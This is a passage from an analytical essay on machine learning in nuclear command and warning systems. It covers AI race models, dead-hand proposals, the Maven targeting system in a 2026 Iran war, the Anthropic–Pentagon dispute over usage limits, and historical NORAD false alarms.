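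Machine learning is likely to be towards the slow end of that range, because governments keep their warning software secret and AI is hard to count (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). States might do better to verify things that inspectors can see, such as how many drones a navy keeps near a rival's submarine bases.

The software's function determines which version of the dilemma applies. Better missile warning may create no dilemma, because if B's system rejects false alarms more reliably, B is less likely to attack A by mistake. Avin and Amadae (2019) observe in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that the United States could lose the most if Russia's nuclear command malfunctioned, so it benefits when Russian systems are secure.

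Avin and Amadae also argue that a state gains by keeping machine learning out of its own nuclear command whatever its rivals do, mainly because researchers had found no robust remedy for the perturbation attacks described earlier. If they are right, each state should hold back without waiting for a treaty. Their argument is convincing for a model that interprets warning data but rather weak for one that predicts when a pump will fail. They also accept that a state's own restraint cannot stop a rival from using machine learning to attack its networks.

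Software for finding submarines is much closer to the first version, because a navy would want it whether or not its rival had it.

### The fear of losing a second strike

According to Jervis, states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm. Secure nuclear forces reduce that harm. In the second version of the table, suppose that a state left behind gets 1.5 instead of 0, because its submarines can retaliate whatever its rival has installed. It then needs to be only 33 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, rather than 67 per cent, before it holds back too. Anything that threatened the submarines would raise that threshold again.

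Submarines and mobile missiles survive because an attacker cannot find and follow them for long enough to hit them. Machine learning might change this by searching many satellite images for missile trucks, or by guiding uncrewed vessels that shadow submarines. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the more a country doubts its ability to retaliate, the more attractive risky automation will seem. Such a country might speed up its warning system, raise its alert level, let field commanders launch without further orders, or automate part of the launch process. It might even plan to strike first. These measures strengthen positive control, since more weapons would be launched before an attack could destroy them, but they weaken negative control, since fewer people would have time to stop a mistake.

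A government can take all of these steps in response to a capability its rival does not actually have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) on the possibility that the mere impression of such a capability could undermine deterrence. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling a weapon. An exaggerated claim about a new detection algorithm could be enough to raise the risk.

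States with small arsenals have the most reason to worry. Suppose, for example, that an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each mobile launcher, that better software raises this to 98 per cent, and that the result for each launcher is independent of the others.

| Launchers | Chance that at least one survives, old software | Chance that at least one survives, new software |
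|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 98% |

The same improvement barely affects the larger force but removes most of the smaller state's confidence. It is also optimistic to assume that each truck is found independently of the others, because software that has learned to recognise one kind of truck under one kind of camouflage netting will probably find many of them at once.

According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about a false report of an attack, while Chinese officials worry more that their sensors would miss a sudden strike. China has invested in AI for decision support partly for this reason. A state that expects to lose its whole deterrent in a surprise attack might set a low alarm threshold and accept more false alarms, which would also put its neighbours at risk. This account dates from 2019, when China had far fewer warheads than it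 has now, so the fear may since have eased.

Insecure governments may also worry about their own officers. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup could automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. A foreign promise to leave the regime's submarines alone would not reduce that motive.

### How competition can lower safety

Competition can affect how carefully a state builds its systems as well as whether it builds them. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known formal model of this. Rendall and colleagues cite it on how a race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with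 the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI works. At maximum enmity, losing is as bad as the disaster.

In a race between two teams with maximum enmity, each team is equally likely to have any skill level from 0 to 1. If both skill levels are public, the weaker team will accept almost any risk to win. The leader can stay ahead only by cutting its safety level to the size of its lead, so that the other team can't overtake it even with no safety. The lead averages one-third, so the leader's safety level does too, and the average chance of disaster is two-thirds.

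If neither team knows any skill level, even its own, each settles on a safety level of one-half, because a team that took slightly more risk would gain as much from the better chance of winning as it would lose from the greater chance of disaster. The chance of disaster is therefore one-half, lower than when both teams knew who was ahead. More generally, danger in the model rises with enmity and with how much teams know about their own and each other's abilities, and extra teams can increase it.

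This is consistent with the case for verification, which concerns a different kind of information. An arms inspector reports whether a rival has kept an agreement, while the teams in the model have no agreement and learn how capable their rivals are.

The model fits nuclear command badly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why there is no GDP race. Early warning has no such goal. A state that installs a good classifier two years after its rival still benefits from it, and can deter an attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive. In the model, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, whereas a fault in any nuclear state's system could start a war. If two states each ran a 1 per cent risk of this every year, the combined annual risk would be about 2 per cent, and the state with the less advanced technology would contribute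 half of it.

Information could also have the opposite effect, because a government that learns how poor its rival is at finding submarines has less reason to hurry. The model's trade-off between speed and safety does apply here, since a defence ministry that expects a rival to deploy a new system next year will be tempted to shorten its own tests.

### Threats that a leader cannot take back

Some theorists think automation could also make nuclear threats easier to believe. A threat to attack a state that can retaliate is hard to take seriously, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state could instead raise the risk of war without promising to start one. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together, one of whom moves towards the drop to frighten the other into giving way. In another version,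 two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car, so only the other can swerve to avoid a crash.

Leaders can already give up some control by putting forces on alert or letting junior commanders fire, but somebody still has to decide to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that an automated system gives up more control, because a program doesn't account for the harm of a nuclear war unless its programmers design it to. People still design the system, switch it on and may be able to override it. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the public gave the theory some support, though not consistently.

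Even a very small added risk of nuclear war can make a threatened state give way. If only expected losses matter, the state should give way when *pL* is greater than *V*, where *p* is the chance that defiance leads to nuclear war, *L* is the loss from such a war, and *V* is the value of what is in dispute. If the loss would be a thousand times the value of the disputed territory, any *p* above 0.1 per cent is enough. The state making the threat would suffer in the same war, so it needs either a much greater interest in the dispute or a much greater tolerance for risk. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives the example of a Russia that invades Estonia or Poland and threatens nuclear use if NATO intervenes.

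Under this theory, a state's best reply to a rival's automated threat is to keep control and back down rather than copy it, because if both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels, both die. The advantage goes to whoever commits first, which could lead a state to switch on an untested system early in a crisis.

The commitment also works only if the rival knows about it and believes it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that it is difficult to demonstrate what software will do before a crisis begins. A government that automates its forces but can't prove it has given up control and gained nothing. Publishing the code might convince the rival, but would also help the rival trick or disable the system. It would be easier to bluff by claiming to have automated while secretly leaving a person in charge, so rivals would presumably discount the claim.

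### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal for automated retaliation is defensive. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand", a system to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed or cut off the leadership. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the case, hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so an enemy might hope to cripple American command before the president could act. Lowther and McGiffin conceded that an automated response based on AI "might seem unfathomable", but thought it might be necessary to preserve deterrence.

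A dead hand could also make a leader less likely to launch on an ambiguous warning, because the leader would know that retaliation would follow a real attack even if they waited. Horowitz and colleagues report that former Soviet officers gave this as the purpose of Perimeter. This argument is better than the one about credible threats, partly because the effect doesn't depend on the enemy knowing about the system.

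The objections that Schwartz and Horowitz collect are mostly about failure. Besides the false alarms and missing training data described earlier, there is the risk that hackers might trigger or disable the system. Software can also make a mistake faster than people can correct it, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed. Even Cox and Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz count among the relative optimists about AI, want a person to make every decision about targeting and nuclear use.

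The United States also may not have the problem that the dead hand is supposed to solve. The timelines in the previous section suggest that hypersonic gliders hardly shorten an attack from Russia, though weapons fired from near the coast leave very little time. American submarines can retaliate after the attack has landed if someone with authority is alive and can reach them. More radio routes would help, and so would giving a surviving commander authority in advance, as presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. An officer with that authority might misuse it, but might also notice that a warning made no sense.

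For a rough estimate of how reliable a dead hand would have to be, suppose, as before, that the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and that the dead hand would halve it. It would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. To break even, it must not launch by mistake more often than that, even if it never makes other countries more nervous. The requirement is stricter if the submarines already deter nearly all the attacks that a dead hand would deter. Nobody could establish such a low rate by observation. The proposal would also contradict the principle, adopted by Congress in the 2025 defence authorisation act, that nuclear use requires positive human actions.

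### Why the race may be slower than the theory suggests

Horowitz and colleagues doubt that machine learning will make second-strike forces, especially submarines, much easier to destroy. The fear for these forces depends on that assumption. A navy hunting a submarine has to detect an object, identify it as a missile submarine, locate it precisely, track it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. If the navy had a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, it would have about a 59 per cent chance of destroying one submarine, but only about a 12 per cent chance of destroying all four submarines of a small fleet at sea. A single surviving submarine could still devastate several cities.

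Most of the obstacles are physical. Cheap underwater drones have room only for short-range sensors, so covering even a small area of ocean would take a great many of them. Their batteries run down, and gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature are too slow to follow a submarine. Underwater messages travel only a short distance and carry little data, while relays on the surface are easy to jam. Machine learning has improved greatly since 2019, which doesn't fix the limits on batteries or communication but could help get more information out of each faint signal, so the argument is less secure than it was.

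Submarines are easier to detect in narrow passages than in open ocean. Horowitz and colleagues name only China and Britain as countries whose submarines must go through such passages to reach their main targets. China also has mobile land-based missiles, and both countries could use decoys or destroy the sensors there.

The sceptics' case is weaker for missiles on land. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who think that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable, have described satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones adding coverage. Between passes, a truck carrying a missile at 40 kilometres an hour covers 16 kilometres. Horowitz and colleagues object that this assumes nobody has jammed or attacked the sensors, and that an attacker must find every launcher at about the same time. But more satellites would shorten the gap, and machine learning is good at searching images.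 Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligent attacker. A rich country can probably afford them more easily than a poor one.

Secrecy slows the race in some ways. Training a classifier to recognize submarines by sound requires recordings, which navies try hard to stop others from making. A government also can't match an improvement in a rival's software that it never hears about. But it may imagine a greater threat than the real one, and Rendall and colleagues warn that uncertainty about AI could convince each of two states that it would win a war.

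Military caution limits adoption more dependably, at least in the United States. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, wanted the new B-21 bomber to carry a crew and said, "I like the man in the loop". Horowitz and colleagues expected most nuclear-armed states to be wary of further automation in warning and command. The main exceptions were that states might use software alongside people to reduce false alarms, or might automate because they feared losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

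The second exception is serious because caution is likely to fail in the states whose forces are most exposed. Russia has a large arsenal but fears that American missile defences and precision weapons could neutralise it. Its response includes Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which President Putin announced in 2018. One Russian report suggested that Poseidon might use AI to evade pursuers, though the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects its route planning to be simple for reliability.

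## Observed use: how AI in conventional forces reaches nuclear ones

American generals' caution about nuclear weapons has not slowed the spread of AI through the rest of their forces. In 2026 the United States relied heavily on AI in a war against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. Some of the satellites, networks and people that support conventional forces also serve the nuclear mission. Software that officers adopt for conventional war can therefore influence a nuclear decision even if nobody installs it in NC3.

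### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. The project's best-known product is now the Maven Smart System, a map-based program built mainly by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how an officer uses it. Image classifiers draw a yellow box around each possible target in live satellite or drone video. The officer selects one, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. In 2024 the version for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources.

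Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can question it in ordinary language, and it can search thousands of the classifiers' detections for patterns. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can request ranked lists of one kind of target, such as radar stations, communications nodes or senior commanders. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

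### What the Iran campaign measured

The campaign began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by a White House count, more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure how much force the United States used, and Maven's contribution to them is unknown. The totals also depend on how many aircraft and missiles were available, and planners could have prepared much of the first day's target list before the war. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance (Al-Monitor, 2026).

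The closest thing to a measurement of Maven itself comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting team of about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a team from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. However, an exercise has no real enemy trying to deceive the sensors. There is less evidence for claims about speed. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's statement that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days. Neither official gave a test result. There seem to be no public figures for how many of Maven's suggestions were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones the reviewing officers caught.

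On the first day of the Iran war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In Klare's account of a preliminary military assessment, intelligence maps failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school, and it went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. If the preliminary account is right, the software could have worked as designed and still put the school on the list because the data were out of date.

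*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an earlier case, the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it that killed two men. A survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, this was a different kind of error, because the classifier correctly detected a vehicle and people misinterpreted what it meant. Missile warning also involves both detection and discrimination, and improving detection does not necessarily improve discrimination.

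Shabibi also analysed Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, but this is only a correlation, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified.

### Shared satellites and radars

Infrared warning satellites and hardened communications satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and Hays notes that the Pentagon's command centre manages both. This overlap has some benefits for machine learning, because each missile Iran fires can give engineers a real recording for training a warning classifier.

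But a classifier trained this way will be best at recognising regional missiles. Commanders also accept more false alarms for these missiles. If the FORGE ground system ran one model for both missions, an update meant to protect troops in the Gulf could change what NORAD's officers see. Engineers could set a separate threshold for each mission, but this would not correct the imbalance in the training examples.

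Entanglement on the enemy's side may be more dangerous. American forces struck more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in Iran without any risk of cutting a nuclear command link. In a war with China or Russia, if an officer asked targeting software for every important radar or communications node, the results could include some that warn of nuclear attack or carry nuclear orders. The officer might destroy one without knowing what it was, and the enemy might conclude that a nuclear first strike had begun. Human planners can make this mistake too. Software might be better at avoiding it if analysts had labelled the nuclear sites in the database, but analysts do not always know which sites are nuclear.

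### Shared networks: CJADC2 and Golden Dome

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, is the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies. Integrating NC3 is the fourth of five lines of effort in its strategy (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Maven is also becoming central to CJADC2. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget. In his memo, he called for AI-enabled decision-making to be "the cornerstone" of the CJADC2 strategy.

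On paper, CJADC2 connects Maven to nuclear command, but it is much less clear how far the connection exists in practice. According to CSIS, the GAO found in 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. Hays describes the effort as focused on conventional operations, but considers its tools for detecting threats and sharing information directly relevant to NC3. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command already uses Maven. That presumably includes Strategic Command, but what it uses Maven for is not public.

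Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, creates another link, because shooting down missiles requires much of the same sensor data as warning of them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has said that "we need AI for things like Golden Dome". According to SecurityWeek, his example was having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile that a human operator might be unable to pick out by eye. Ninety seconds is a realistic deadline for firing an interceptor at a glider that radar has only just detected, but infrared satellites should have warned the president much earlier.

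The two uses also need very different levels of certainty. Let *F* be the harm from acting on a false track and *M* the harm from ignoring a real missile. Acting makes sense when the chance of a real missile exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If wasting an interceptor does 1 unit of harm and missing a warhead does 999, the program should fire at anything with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being a missile. For a nuclear launch by a country whose submarines can retaliate later, the harms are closer to the reverse, and the president would need to be at least 99.9 per cent sure.

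Golden Dome's software could therefore be right to fire at an object that is probably harmless. Officers on a threat conference might hear that interceptors were launching and take this as confirmation of an attack. Designers could reduce this danger by having the system report the estimated probability that the object is a threat whenever it reports a launch.

### Staff who already trust the tools

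In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "AI-first" strategy for the whole department. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users that month and more than 100,000 by September. Officers usually change posts every few years, so some future nuclear staff will have learned to assess threats with Maven or a similar system.

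*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that AI tools become normal as they spread through offices and operations, and that people may give up careful consideration for speed. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approving a target could become "a mere formality". Neither offers a measurement, and experience might instead make people more careful. An officer who has seen Maven repeatedly mislabel trucks may be more likely to catch errors than one who first uses such software in a nuclear command post.

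Much probably depends on whether users find out about the mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not who makes the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

### How a conventional tool can shape a nuclear assessment

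The routes described above can bring AI into nuclear decisions without a government having to decide to automate nuclear command, which somebody could oppose. For example, during a crisis over Taiwan, an image classifier might indicate that Chinese mobile missiles have left their bases. A language model summarises this along with forty other reports and describes it as preparation for an attack. The summary reaches Strategic Command, and officers there find the next sensor alarm easier to believe. Both programs are conventional intelligence tools, so they could influence the assessment without having gone through nuclear certification.

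This is what General Cotton called "indirect integration". Isabelle Williams makes a similar argument in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026). She writes that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments. She wants every nuclear-armed state to have its nuclear safeguards independently reviewed, with AI taken into account. Such a review could trace each statement in the president's briefing back to its source, which would identify tools that nobody classifies as nuclear.

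Intelligence has always shaped nuclear assessments, and human analysts also misread it. A good classifier might even prevent a disaster by showing, during a false alarm, that the missiles were still at their bases. The new danger is that several agencies using the same language model may all send Strategic Command the same mistake, just as a single model reading two sensors may misread both.

### Companies that build the models

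Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. Williams adds that people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

The Pentagon has also found it hard to change suppliers. Emil Michael admitted in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", meaning Anthropic, and that connecting another company's model to classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks. Palantir says its software can work with different models, but a new model may summarise the same reports differently, so users would have to learn its weaknesses.

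Companies can also refuse work. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. Anthropic agreed to military use of Claude but prohibited its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused to drop these limits, and the two sides came to argue about a hypothetical missile attack on the United States as well.

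### The missile question in the Anthropic dispute

Albergotti first reported the exchange in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026). In early December 2025, Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse, because of its rule on autonomous weapons, to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles if they were flying towards the United States. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) dates the conversation to January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. In that version, a defence official summarised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out".

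Anthropic called this account "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of its proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence, and Amodei repeated in February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence. No transcript of the disputed exchange is public, so outsiders cannot determine what Amodei said in it.

In the wider disagreement, the Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that commanders cannot run operations around a company's exceptions. It also said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons. Amodei replied that frontier AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Fortune (2026) reported. Both sides have a point. No country would want its missile defence to depend on a phone call to a company, but a model may be unfit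 for a use that its contract permits.

The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires its contractors to remove Claude from their military products. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

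The scenario was about shooting missiles down, not launching them, and a senior defence official told reporters that no policy under consideration would let AI decide to use nuclear weapons. Still, the scenario suggests that a senior Pentagon official wanted a commercial model to be available during a possible nuclear attack.

### What Iran cannot show about nuclear warning

The Pentagon has probably learned a lot from the war about whether Maven keeps running under a heavy load and whether officers can use it quickly. The war is weaker evidence that faster targeting wins wars. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November.

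The war provides even less evidence about how AI would handle rare nuclear warnings. Suppose a classifier detects 90 per cent of real targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless objects. If one object in ten is a real target, as might be true near an enemy base, two-thirds of its flags will be correct. If only one event in a million is a real attack, about one flag in 56,000 will be correct. An officer who learned to trust the classifier in the first case would be badly misled in the second, even though its error rates are the same.

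Officers in Iran could also send a drone to check what they had hit and correct the next list. The only certain way to check a missile warning is to wait and see whether the warheads arrive, and a president who launches on warning gives up that check.

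## The historical record: earlier automation and false alarms

There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so no warning system has detected a real one. Several have produced false alarms, and the United States has declassified enough documents to explain some of these alarms in detail. These systems relied on rules-based automation, but armed forces adopted it for much the same reasons they now give for wanting machine learning.

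### Why engineers automated the first warning systems

In the early 1950s, American air defence depended on people watching radar screens. An operator who saw an unknown aircraft telephoned its position to a control centre, where others marked it on a plotting board by hand. A large raid could have overwhelmed this system. SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), which began operating in 1958, used computers to combine data from many radars into tracks and work out where fighters could intercept a bomber. Operators still decided which aircraft were hostile and whether to attack them.

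Hays traces the first American warning systems to Soviet nuclear tests, President Eisenhower's fear of a "nuclear Pearl Harbor" and a 1954–55 expert panel that called for better warning. Too much data and fear of a rival were already reasons to automate seventy years ago. Missiles added time pressure because they cross the Arctic in about half an hour, whereas bombers took hours.

In October 1960, soon after the first missile-warning radars began operating, the one in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Staff quickly recognised the report as false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The designers had apparently not prepared the system for the moon. A learned classifier could easily make the same mistake if its training examples contained only missiles, aircraft and satellites.

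Infrared satellites followed around 1970. US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the system compared each heat source with recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, but many harmless sources looked similar. In the first half of 1980, duty officers held 2,159 routine conferences about such events, or about twelve a day, and another 69 about possible threats to North America. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that leaders need a partly automated system to combine and display the sensor data because missiles arrive so quickly.

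Replacing old equipment was another reason to automate. In 1966 NORAD began planning a new computer system, called 427M, which eventually had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a badly managed programme with eight contractors and four Air Force offices controlling the contracts. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs also made NORAD use the military's standard computers, which were poorly suited to processing data as it arrived, and NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements. 427M produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 while engineers were still finishing it. GAO blamed the alarms on faulty procedures and software design, and found no evidence that the purchasing rules had caused them.

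### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also turned to automation because they feared a decapitating strike, which would kill them and cut their communications before they could order retaliation. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter, a system for retaliating after the leadership was dead. This fear had grown by 1983, when the United States was openly planning to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe in response to new Soviet missiles there (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Soviet planners believed a Pershing could reach Moscow in about ten minutes, although the range the United States declared for it was slightly too short. Even the best warning would leave little time to order retaliation, which strengthened the case for finishing Perimeter.

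The fullest accounts rely heavily on interviews with former Soviet officers and designers. In these accounts, Perimeter stayed dormant in peacetime and worked roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switched it on, which gave conditional permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, ground shocks and radiation.
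3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the high command. If it could, the decision stayed there.
4. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leadership, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. These officers could launch special command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to missiles in their silos.

The National Security Archive calls a strike through Perimeter semi-automatic, because people had to launch the command rockets. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise say the system passed authority to a lower-level official. Writers use the nickname "Dead Hand" both for Perimeter and for a fully automatic version with no crew, which causes much of the confusion about the system. Soviet designers reportedly considered the automatic version and rejected it, but no declassified Russian documents confirm this.

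It is also unclear how much choice the bunker crew would have had. They would probably have known little more than that sensors had registered explosions and that Moscow was silent. An officer might have refused to launch, but could hardly have checked whether the attack was real. According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which the Archive cites, Bruce Blair was uneasy that the system left launch orders to a few people "with so much automation".

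Perimeter reportedly passed a full test in late 1984 and entered service soon after. The Archive says that it may have operated into the early 1990s and that only Russian declassification can clarify its later history. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that it still existed and was on duty. He had an obvious reason to say this whether or not it was true. There is no good public evidence about what the system now contains.

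Former Soviet officers saw Perimeter as a way for a leader to wait instead of launching on a doubtful warning. Its two conditions also protected against simple errors, because an earthquake would not normally cut off contact with the General Staff. But one accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow could have met both conditions if the system was already on. Machine learning might distinguish an earthquake from an explosion more reliably, but it would not help the crew determine who had caused the explosion. The United States relied on people to deal with the same fear, keeping a general in an airborne command post at all times from 1961 to 1990.

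### November 1979: a test on the live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning display (Odom, *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation was running to test the 427M computers and somehow reached the main display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated".

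Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre also received some satellite and radar data directly. Within a minute, officers at both saw that the sensors were working normally and detecting no attack. The threat conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes by Brown's account, though the Air Force Historical Foundation counts eight minutes until NORAD's own assessment. By then the president's flying command post had taken off without him, along with ten fighters.

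A famous story about this alarm may actually describe a different one. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The Archive's 2012 account places these calls in November 1979. Other accounts place them on 3 June 1980, when an alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

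NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. The Air Force also spent $16 million to install a test facility outside the command centre.

Machine learning would probably not have prevented this alarm and could have made it worse. A classifier trained on simulated attacks like this one would probably have labelled it an attack with high confidence. A simple rule, such as requiring staff to check the sensors before launching any aircraft, would have been more useful.

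### June 1980: a failing chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 28 May 1980 a fault in the equipment that formatted these messages began replacing zeros with 2s at random. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the Pentagon's alternate command post briefly showed 9,000. The displays cleared so quickly that nobody raised the alert.

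The fault recurred on 3 June. Most of the timings below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
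| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| Soon afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles that have already landed |
| 32 | The threat conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's own screens never showed the false numbers, and its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else. SAC telephoned NORAD and learned that it had no sign of a launch. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected anything, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were getting different numbers.

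Engineers then installed a software fix and tried to reproduce the fault by running the system as it had been on 3 June. On 6 June the false numbers returned, and the fix did not immediately catch them. SAC's bomber crews started their engines again, and SAC ended their alert 17 minutes after the false numbers first appeared on its displays. NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

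Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, but some doubts remain. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark. It is also not obvious how a chip that writes 2s could produce a display of 9,000 missiles.

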